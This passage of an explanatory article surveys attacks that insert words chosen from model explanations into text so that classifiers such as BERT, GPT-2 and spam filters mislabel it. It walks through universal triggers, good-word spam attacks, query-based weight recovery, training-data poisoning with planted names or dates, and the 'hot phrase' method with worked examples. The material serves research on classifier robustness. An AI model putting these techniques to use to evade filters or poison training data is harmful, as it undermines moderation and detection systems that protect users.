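# Text insertion attacks on classifiers guided by model explanations

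## What is an explanation-guided insertion attack?

An explanation-guided insertion attack adds words to a text to make a classifier mislabel it, using an explanation of the classifier to choose the words. A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or business news or technology news. Suppose a classifier correctly labels this film review negative: "The trailer promised a thriller and the film is a two-hour nap." An attacker finds "captivating" in an explanation's list of words that push reviews towards the positive label, and edits the review so that the trailer promised a *captivating* thriller. The label changes to positive, but no human reader would agree, since the extra word if anything sharpens the complaint.

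Real classifiers fail in much the same way. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined several automatic attacks on BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. On film reviews, 66 percent of the successful attacks by one method, CLARE, changed only one word. On news, the classifier repeatedly labelled business stories as technology after the word "online" was inserted. These methods found their words by trial and error, as did some spammers who padded junk mail with innocent words in the early 2000s. An attacker can instead use an explanation of the classifier's predictions to choose the words.

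The classifier gives a text $x$ a score $f(x)$ for a label, usually a probability between 0 and 1. With two labels, it assigns the label when the score passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. With more than two, it assigns the label with the highest score. The target label is the one the attacker wants. In the invented example, the target label is "positive", and its score might rise from 0.20 to 0.65. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label.

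### Inserting, replacing and rewriting

An insertion leaves every original word in place. A replacement swaps words. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the opening of a news item changes from "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill", and space becomes the "ultimate" instead of the "final" frontier. Rewriting produces a new sentence. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) did this to Bangla sentences by translating them into English and back. One attack can mix these operations. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017) ranks the words of a text by their contribution to its current label. It then works down the list, deleting some adverbs, putting an adverb in front of some adjectives and replacing the remaining words, until the label changes.

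Insertion has a practical attraction. A replacement has to fit the sentence it lands in, whereas an attacker can put the same added phrase into a thousand texts without reading them. Researchers call a phrase built for that purpose a universal trigger. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, write the search for one as

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\, L\big(f(x;t),\,\hat y\big),$$

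where $t$ is the trigger, $x;t$ is the text with the trigger attached, $\hat y$ is the target label and $L$ is a loss that shrinks as the model moves towards that label. The average runs over a whole collection $D$, so the search rewards a phrase for working on most texts, even if some other phrase would work better on any given one. Putting "vividly thought-provoking captivating" in front of negative film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 0.89 to 0.09.

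Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues define a word's single-word flip capability as the share of correctly classified sentences whose predicted label changes when that word replaces some other word in the sentence. In their experiments, 95 percent of words could flip at least 6.5 percent of sentences, ignoring whether the sentences kept their meaning or fluency. A few flips are therefore weak evidence that a word is unusually effective, or that the explanation used to choose it was good.

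### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients and anything else its owner could. More often, the model is available only through a website or programming interface, so the attacker can only send in texts and read the output. The output may be a score or just a label, as in the "hard-label" setting of *PivotAttack* (2026). An attacker with no access at all has to build the phrase on another model and hope that it transfers to the target.

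It is safer to state what the attacker sees than to rely on the usual terms, which don't clearly separate these cases. "Black-box" covers both attackers who see the model's scores and those who see only its labels, and "grey-box" has no settled meaning. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use "grey-box" for an attacker who needs full access to the model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. Ahmed and colleagues use it for an attack that queries the model to rank words, without using its gradients.

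Finding an effective phrase can also require more access to the classifier than inserting it. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues describe an insider who uses a classifier's gradients to identify the most effective words and leaks the list to outsiders. An operator may also reveal this information by attaching an explanation to every decision. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that an adversary can use such explanations to design better attacks. *XSub* (2024) presents one such attack, which replaces features and needs a constant number of queries.

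### How an explanation assigns importance to words

An attribution gives each word $w_i$ in a single text $w_1,\dots,w_d$ a number $\phi_i$ for its contribution to the score. A neural network represents each word $w_i$ by an embedding $e_i$, which is a list of numbers. The first two methods below need access to the embeddings.

Gradient saliency measures how fast the score would change if the embedding of a word moved slightly:

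$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert \quad\text{or}\quad \phi_i = e_i\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}.$$

The left-hand version has no sign, so it shows which words the score is sensitive to but not whether they raise or lower it. The sign of the right-hand version shows that direction. Both take little compute, but both can mislead where the score has flattened out. A word that raised the score to 0.99 may have a gradient near zero, because a little more of it would barely change the score.

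Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$ without content, for text typically an embedding of zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real input:

$$\phi_i = (e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha .$$

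The attributions then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. For example, if the baseline scores 0.50 and the review scores 0.20, the attributions of the review's words sum to −0.30.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Delete a word, run the classifier again and note the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x)-f(x\text{ without }w_i).$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied occlusion to words and phrases as well as to units inside the network. Scoring each word in a text of $d$ words takes $d+1$ queries. Occlusion can underrate redundant words. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", deleting either one may barely change the score, so occlusion rates both as unimportant.

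LIME deletes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a single prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. For text this means making many copies with random words missing, scoring each copy and fitting a linear regression to the scores. In a common form the method chooses the $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k\Big(f(x_k)-\phi_0-\sum_i \phi_i m_{ki}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\phi_i^2,$$

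where $m_{ki}$ is 1 if copy $k$ kept word $i$ and 0 if not, $\pi_k$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\lambda$ discourages large coefficients. The result depends on how many copies one draws and how one weights them.

SHAP takes its formula from a problem in game theory, how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in score when the word joins the others, taken over every order in which the words could arrive:

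$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all words and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score, an absent feature must get zero, and if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever else is present, its attribution in the first model must not be smaller. The proof applies to a given $v$, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, someone has to decide whether an absent word means a gap, a mask symbol or an average over other texts, and the choice affects the result. The sum also has $2^{d-1}$ terms for each word, so practitioners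 estimate it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

The methods can disagree on whether a word raises or lowers the score, even in a two-word text. Suppose the positive score is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.40 for "not", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.70 for "not bad". Occlusion gives "bad" an attribution of 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30, so an attacker who trusted it would add "bad" to a list of words that make reviews positive. SHAP averages that +0.30 with the −0.40 change from adding "bad" to an empty text, and gives −0.05. A LIME regression on all four versions with equal weights also gives −0.05. LIME and SHAP often agree on longer texts too. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) found a correlation of 0.8 between their word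 scores on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 intents.

### From one text to the whole model

All five methods score words that are already in the text. No attribution of the invented review could have suggested "captivating", because the review did not contain that word. An attacker looking for words to insert therefore needs another source, such as a global explanation. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes what moves the model's score across many texts, for instance as a list of its strongest cue words.

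Pooling local attributions is one way to get such a list. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* did this for each class of customer query, then used the language model GPT-4o to add keywords from a wrong class to test queries or replace existing words with them. A RoBERTa classifier (a close relative of BERT) classified 92.63 percent of ordinary Banking77 queries correctly, but only 70.29 percent of the altered ones. The keywords came from attributions computed on a different model, Llama 3, so the attack transferred between models. Because the altered set mixes additions with replacements, the drop cannot be credited to insertion alone.

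The other way is to train a simple model, the student, to imitate the complex one, the teacher. The student is usually linear, with one coefficient per word:

$$g(x)=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j c_j(x)\Big),$$

where $c_j(x)$ measures how much of word $j$ the text contains and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The training labels are the teacher's own predictions, so nobody needs to know the true ones. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, applied this to a BERT classifier that separated genuine hotel reviews from fakes. They collected 13,700 further reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded BERT's prediction for each, trained a linear student on the results and took the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each class. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of the collected reviews. On roughly one review in eight, then, the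 two models part company, and a high coefficient in the student is a lead to try out on the teacher.

### Measuring success

The commonest measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{eligible texts whose label changes as the attacker wants}}{\text{eligible texts}}.$$

Ahmed and colleagues, like many others, count a text as eligible only if the model labelled it correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model labels correctly after the attack. If the attack is applied only to eligible texts, accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy × (1 − success rate).

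A tutorial for TextAttack, a software library for testing text classifiers, includes a deliberately silly attack that replaces words in news stories with "banana". The classifier labeled all ten stories correctly before the attack and misclassified eight afterward, so the attack's success rate was 80 percent and the classifier's accuracy under attack was 20 percent. The attack was untargeted. Seven of the eight changed stories were classified as "World" and one as "Business", so an attacker who wanted "Business" would have succeeded only once. For the three-word trigger of Arockiaraj and colleagues, the fall from 0.89 to 0.09 gives a success rate of about 90 percent, assuming that the trigger did not correct any review the model had previously misclassified.

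The score shift is the score after the insertion minus the score before it, on the same text:

$$\Delta = f(x;t)-f(x).$$

The size of the shift captures changes that the success rate misses. A text that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its label with a shift of 0.02, while one that goes from 0.05 to 0.45 counts as a failure despite a shift twenty times as large. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues track the fall in confidence and treat a large one as a partial success. Any of these measures can be computed on the texts the attacker used to find the phrase or on held-out texts, and the results can differ substantially.

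An attack's success means little unless the edit leaves the text's true label unchanged. Vadillo and colleagues write this condition as $f(x)\neq h(x)=y_x$ after the change, where $f(x)$ here is the label the model assigns, $h(x)$ is the label a human reader assigns, and $y_x$ is the true label. If someone adds "I loved every minute" to a hostile review and its score rises, the classifier may simply have classified the new text correctly.

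Making a trigger more natural can turn it into a real statement of opinion. The older trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion, so a glowing review that starts with it is still a glowing review. Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted phrases that a reader would find natural, and their method cut accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 0.04. But one of the phrases is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a reader could fairly call a review that starts with those words negative, or at least mixed. Scoring against the original label counts every such case as the model's error.

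Researchers use rules and proxies to keep edits from changing a text's correct label. Ahmed and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new sentences, as computed by a language model, and let their word-swap attack change no more than 20 percent of the words. Similarity is an imperfect proxy because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct label while barely changing the similarity score. Arora and colleagues had people edit hotel reviews and told them to preserve the experience each review conveyed. Editors could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not add that the staff was unfriendly. The researchers also inspected the edits by hand. Asking readers whether an edited review was still fake would have been unreliable, because people correctly distinguish fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60 percent of the time.

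### Two neighbouring attacks

An insertion attack alters only the text that a classifier receives. Xu, Ma and colleagues call this evasion. In a poisoning attack, the adversary instead tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. An adversary can carry out evasion just by submitting a text, without the access to the training set that poisoning requires.

Other attacks try to change the explanation itself. *eXIAA* (2025), for example, alters an image so that the explanation changes but the prediction stays the same, which might mislead a doctor who relies on the highlighted regions. In an explanation-guided insertion attack, the attacker uses the explanation as a source of information, so a more accurate explanation is more useful. The two kinds of attack can overlap, because a single edit may change both the label and the explanation shown beside it. Vadillo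 and colleagues examine these combinations and argue that people may be easier to fool with a wrong label when a plausible explanation accompanies it.

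## Why does adding a few words move the score?

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. They gave every word a fixed weight and added up the weights of the words in a message:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_i w_i x_i .$$

Here $p$ is the score for spam, $b$ is a constant, $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero at $p=0.5$ and positive when spam is the more likely label. Inserting a new word adds its weight to the sum. The words that suggest spam keep their positive weights, but enough words with negative weights can outweigh them.

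In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, the weights come from word frequencies. The method assumes that within spam, and within legitimate mail, the presence of one word gives no information about the presence of another. The probability of a message is then a product of word probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}.$$

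A word that occurs in 2 percent of legitimate messages and 1 percent of spam gets a weight of about −0.7, regardless of its meaning.

Suppose a spam message has log-odds of 2.0, so its score is 0.88. The spammer adds three words with weights of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. The log-odds fall to −0.4 and the score to 0.40, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the message gets through. If the spammer adds the same words to a more blatant message with log-odds of 6.0, the log-odds also fall by 2.4, to 3.6, but the score only falls from 0.998 to 0.973.

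The same shift in log-odds can therefore change the probability by very different amounts. The slope of the score against the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.002 at a score of 0.998. Someone who tried the three words only on the blatant message might discard them as useless, although eight words of the same average weight would get even that message through. The average score shift also depends on how many test texts started near the threshold, so it is best to compare two phrases on the same texts or in log-odds.

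Some filters count a word every time it occurs, as POPFile did. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) exploited this by appending the nearly neutral word "one" a thousand times to a real pharmacy advertisement with log-odds of 8.67. POPFile's probabilities for "one" were 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for legitimate mail, giving it a weight of −0.143. A thousand copies should lower the log-odds to about −134, which matches POPFile's new spam probability of roughly $6\times10^{-59}$. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough to bring the log-odds below zero.

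### Good word attacks

Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find useful words without seeing inside the filter. His reason was that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of work, which differ for every recipient. Graham-Cumming's experiments, presented in 2004, only partly supported this argument. Adding random words got 0.04 percent of the modified spam delivered. But when each message contained a remote image that showed the sender whether it had arrived, 10,000 messages to a single user were enough to identify a small set of words that worked.

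Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek then measured how many words an attacker needs. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. Each filter served all users, so it lacked the private vocabulary Graham was counting on. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which is also linear but learns all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10 percent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

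In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages this way. Words that are common in ordinary English did help, but hundreds or thousands were needed. The best passive method ranked words by how much more frequent they were in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. The best source of ordinary English depended on the filter, even though both filters had been trained on the same messages. Words from Reuters news stories worked best against naive Bayes, where 112 were enough, and worst against maxent, where 735 were needed. The reverse was true of words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

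In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the label flips. This yields two messages that differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker then tests each dictionary word by adding it to the message that is barely spam. If the filter now labels that message legitimate, the added word must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek called this the First-N attack because it stops after finding the first $N$ good words.

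The Best-N attack looks for the good words that lower a message's spam score the most. It adds a good word and a spammy word to a message that the filter barely classifies as spam. If the message gets through, the good word must outweigh the spammy one. Repeating the test with different spammy words sorts the good words by strength.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets. For the passive methods, it shows the best source of English for each filter.

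| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent English words | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in English, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Maxent was the more accurate filter, missing 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but the active attacks needed far fewer words to get spam past it because its weights were more extreme. The most negative feature in the maxent filter supplied 63 percent of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained maxent with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but maxent was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

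Retraining on attacked messages worked much better. Before retraining, the active attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for maxent. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 test messages to the training data, with good words inserted into the spam, and gave them extra weight. Both retrained filters blocked about as much spam in the other 5,000 test messages, attacked or not, as the original filters had blocked without an attack. A word that spammers overuse stops being evidence of legitimate mail. This protection lasts only until spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that filters could be retrained faster than that.

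### Recovering the weights by queries

An attacker who can see a linear filter's exact scores can find each word's weight by adding the word to a text, converting the scores before and after to log-odds, and subtracting the first from the second. *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, addresses the harder case in which the attacker sees only labels.

Their procedure for recovering weights applies to continuous features. Like the First-N attack, it starts with two inputs that have different labels and differ in a single feature. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker can set the size of this feature's weight to 1. A binary search on the feature's value then finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker moves the feature by one unit, which puts the input a distance of 1 from the boundary,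 and then measures how much each other feature must change to flip the label back. If a feature must change by 4 units, its weight is a quarter as large. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the attacker can make the estimates as precise as desired.

This doesn't apply to words that are either present or absent, because a word can't be partly inserted. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. Suppose a filter has a whole-number threshold and gives one word a weight of 0.5 and every other word a whole-number weight. The word with weight 0.5 can change the label only if the weights of some set of the other words add up exactly to the threshold. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem.

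An attacker can evade the classifier without knowing its weights. The attacker starts from a message that gets through and lists its differences from the spam they want to send. They then drop any difference that isn't needed, replace any two with a single new one where that still works, and repeat until neither step is possible. The result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the replacement step would have found it. Using a dictionary of 23,000 words, Lowd and Meek needed a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent, typically within 17 percent of the minimum. The search took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent, though restricting it to 1,000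 common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against maxent, the search failed at the start because changing words in the body of the message never flipped the label.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a broader family of classifiers, and again the attacker does not have to reconstruct the boundary.

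### Why neural classifiers share the weakness

A neural classifier also learns to use whatever predicts the label, even though it has no list of word weights. Standard training minimises the average error over the training texts. If a word tends to accompany a label, relying on it lowers that error, even if the word is irrelevant to the question. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways a word can become associated with a label. First, the label may cause the word to appear, as when moderators tag posts they have judged to be spam and the tag stays in the training text. Second, the word and the label may have a common cause. For instance, a film festival may select good films and also lead reviewers to mention its host city. Third, the people who assembled the dataset may have kept mostly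 texts in which the word and the label occurred together.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested how few examples a model needs to learn a shortcut based on actors' names. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify about 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3 percent of these reviews, they replaced the original actor's name with one of two chosen names, one used only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. The model correctly classified 84 percent of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54 percent when the name was replaced with the one from the negative training reviews. The opposite substitution lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent. When the chosen names appeared in 1 percent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

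Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name reached the output. They ran the model on a review with a neutral name, replaced selected internal values with those from the same review with the "bad" actor, and observed how the prediction changed. Attention heads are components of a language model that copy information from some words to the positions of others. A few heads in the late layers picked up the name and added evidence for a label directly to the model's running total, much as a weighted word adds to a spam filter's score. Transferring only this pathway reproduced 57 percent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones.

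The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-2. Grunenwald and colleagues used the same reviews with DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and put the names into 5 percent of the training texts. Accuracy was 76 percent on unaltered reviews, 87 percent with a matching actor and 57 percent with a misleading one. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, so a fully trained model might behave differently. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) adapted larger models, of up to 8 billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters. In one test they inserted a date into every training text of one class. When they then inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 to that class.

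A date that appears in every text of one class and in none of the other predicts the label far better than most real words do. Mateos Salles and colleagues themselves found that few words in ordinary datasets predict the label well on their own. Experiments with planted cues show that a model will use a shortcut if one is available, but they overstate how much a typical inserted word can move the score. Weaker shortcuts occur naturally. *UNMASK* (2026) found, for example, that BERT and RoBERTa treat negation words as evidence that one sentence contradicts another.

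If these shortcuts come from the training data, a model that wasn't trained on the data should be much less affected. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with misinformation detectors. A language model rewrote true and false items in simple or complex vocabulary, so that each style was paired with one label in the training set and with the opposite label in the test set. The average accuracy of a BERT detector dropped from 78 to 7 percent. Mistral, a language model that was prompted for a verdict but not trained on the data, stayed at 54 percent. The shortcut didn't affect Mistral, but its accuracy was poor even without the shortcut.

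### Where context breaks the sum

In a linear filter, a word adds the same amount to the score in every message, but in a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, its effect depends on the other words. An attention head takes a weighted average of the words it reads, with weights that sum to 1, so an added word takes some of the weight away from the others. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without information about word positions cannot represent a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases. For example, a sum would be twice as large for the text "perfect perfect" as for "perfect", but an average would be the same for both.

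Real transformers do receive word positions and could in principle count the copies. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed an exact sum of word weights. The models' outputs still stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated. As a better approximation, they proposed giving each word $t$ both a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$:

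$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

On real reviews with up to ten words deleted, this formula predicted the models' outputs with up to 70 percent less error than the best competing method.

The formula also gives the effect of an insertion. If a text has log-odds $F$ and the new word receives a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the log-odds change by

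$$\alpha\,\big(v-F\big).$$

A word with a value of −4 and a share of one tenth lowers the log-odds of a text at 2.0 by 0.6 and of a text at 6.0 by 1.0. In a linear filter, it would lower both by the same amount. In a text twice as long, the word's share and its effect are roughly halved. A word with a value of 1 lowers the log-odds of a text at 2.0, even though the word is evidence for the label. Repeating a word pulls the log-odds towards the word's own value but never past it. If "one" had a value of −0.143, no number of copies could take a message below −0.143, let alone to −134.

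Even this formula misses some effects of context. In the earlier example, "not" and "bad" each scored below 0.5 for the positive label, but "not bad" scored 0.70. The formula can't produce that score, because a weighted average of two negative log-odds is always negative. To get "not bad" right, a model has to change the value of "bad" according to the word before it, and an inserted word can change the value of its neighbours in the same way.

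## How is an explanation turned into inserted or rewritten text?

An explanation supplies single words, but the attacker must still decide where to insert them and what sentence to put them in. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) developed a procedure for both in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*. They attacked two convolutional networks, which classify a text by detecting short patterns in it. One processes text character by character and sorts encyclopedia descriptions from DBpedia into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. The other processes whole words and labels reviews as positive or negative, or statements as objective or subjective. These small networks predate BERT, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later attacks use most of the same steps.

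Liang and colleagues first tried applying a standard image attack to text. The attack changes every input value slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. People don't notice a slightly different pixel, but even the smallest change to a letter produces another letter. The attack made the classifier label a description of a motorcycle as "company", but the new text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400". The researchers concluded that they had to work with whole words and phrases.

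### From gradients to hot phrases

The character network represents each character $i$ as a list of numbers $x_{ik}$, all zero except for a single 1. For every training text, Liang and colleagues computed the gradient of the cost $J$, the quantity that training minimises, and gave each character a score of

$$g_i=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ik}}\right| .$$

The 50 characters with the highest scores in a text are its hot characters. A word containing at least three of them is a hot word. Neighbouring hot words form a hot phrase, and a hot word with no hot neighbour is a phrase by itself. The researchers grouped the phrases by the label of the text they came from and called the most frequent ones in each class its hot training phrases. For the word-level network, they skipped the characters and took the words with the largest gradients.

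The list for buildings starts with "historic" (7,279 occurrences), "building" (4,954) and "church" (3,978), but "is a" and "is" are also in the top ten. We can expect such entries because the score ignores the sign of the gradient. In the product reviews, "not" ranks first on the negative list and seventh on the positive one. An attacker therefore has to test a hot phrase before relying on it.

The same computation on the text under attack finds its hot sample phrases, the ones its current label depends on most, and these show where to make the change. For example, the network classified a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange as a company with 99.7 percent confidence, and one of the hot phrases began "principal stock exchange of Uganda". When Liang and colleagues inserted "historic" directly before that phrase, the network classified the text as a building with 88.6 percent confidence.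 The word does not fit well, since the exchange was founded in 1997, but no reader would think the text described a building. Liang and colleagues report no trial of the word elsewhere in the text, so it is unclear how much its position contributed.

### Wrapping the phrases in a fact

Inserting one word is often not enough to change the classification, and several stray words would look odd. Liang and colleagues instead inserted a factual statement containing the hot phrases. They borrowed the idea from text watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a document by adding phrases that don't affect its meaning.

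One attack found a true statement to insert by searching the web for a name in the text together with hot phrases of the target class. For example, a description of a Korean pop record mentioned its label, YG Entertainment. After that name, the attack inserted Wikipedia's description of the label, "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea", which contains three hot phrases for the company class ("entertainment", "company" and "founded"). The prediction changed from album (99.9 percent) to company (94.0 percent).

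If they found no suitable fact, they invented one, rejecting any invention that a web search could disprove. They added the sentence "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe" to a description of a light aircraft, and the network's classification changed from means of transportation (99.9 percent) to film (90.2 percent). The original label is still correct because the text still describes an aircraft, but the invented fact makes the text less accurate.

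The fact about YG Entertainment could be turned into a template, "[name], a company founded in [year] in [place]", which an attacker could fill in automatically for any text that names a company. But Liang and colleagues wrote each wrapper for one text and did not test any of them on a batch of texts, as one would with a universal trigger.

A template also makes it harder to tell what moved the score, because the frame has an effect of its own. In a transformer, for instance, any added words take some weight away from the original ones. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the target label, $T[w]$ the template filled with explanation-derived phrases and $T[n]$ the same template filled with neutral words. Then

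$$\ell(x;T[w])-\ell(x)=\underbrace{\ell(x;T[n])-\ell(x)}_{\text{frame}}+\underbrace{\ell(x;T[w])-\ell(x;T[n])}_{\text{phrases}} .$$

Suppose a text has log-odds of −3.0, and the neutral version raises them to −2.2 while the full version raises them to 0.9. The frame then accounts for 0.8 of the total shift of 3.9, and the phrases account for the other 3.1. Liang and colleagues did not test the neutral version.

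The wording around an inserted cue word also determines whether the text's true label stays the same. In a favourable review of *Spider-Man*, changing "last summer" to "last boring summer" switched the word-level network's label from positive (97.8 percent) to negative (90.2 percent). The reviewer's opinion of the film is unchanged, because "boring" describes the previous summer. In a hostile review of a music player, adding a clause about casual listeners "who might think the design is awesome and amazing" switched the label from negative (99.7 percent) to positive (87.3 percent), although the review attributes this praise to hypothetical listeners rather than to the reviewer.

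### Occlusion when the model is closed

Liang and colleagues used occlusion when they had no access to gradients. They replaced one word at a time with the same number of spaces, because the character network is sensitive to the layout of the text and deleting the word would shift everything after it. A 70-word description of a British television series needed 70 variants. Hiding "television" lowered the score for film by 42.2 percentage points, and hiding "British" lowered it by 26.9.

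The class lists were built by taking from each training text the word whose removal changed the classifier's score most. These lists closely resembled those built from gradients. For product reviews, the two methods shared seven of the top ten positive phrases and eight of the top ten negative ones. Each method also found useful words that the other missed.

This version of the attack still requires the classifier's scores, its training texts, and many queries. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts. If they averaged 50 words, building the lists would take 28 million queries, and few online services would fail to notice that many. Building the lists on the researchers' own machine took 107 hours, about as long as computing the gradients.

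### What the experiments measured

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues made 26 cases by hand. They edited one description of a means of transportation so that the classifier would assign it to each of the 13 other classes in turn, then edited one text from each of those classes so that it would be assigned to a different class. All 26 attempts succeeded, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label averaged 84.7 percent. On average, they inserted 2.5 hot phrases per case, altered one phrase of the original (for example, by misspelling "film" as "flim"), and deleted 0.6 phrases. Only six cases used insertion alone, and two used no insertion.

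These cases show that the attack can make a classifier output a label chosen in advance. They don't give a success rate, because a person spent about 15 minutes on each text and could keep adjusting it, and the paper lists no failures. The cases also had no control phrases, so they can't show whether words chosen using the gradients worked better than random words would have.

In a more systematic test, 23 students each classified 20 texts, half of them altered, and marked anything that looked tampered with. They classified 94.2 percent of the originals and 94.8 percent of the altered texts correctly, so the edits had not changed the labels. They marked 240 places, but only 12 of these were among the 594 actual changes.

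### Learning word importance from other data

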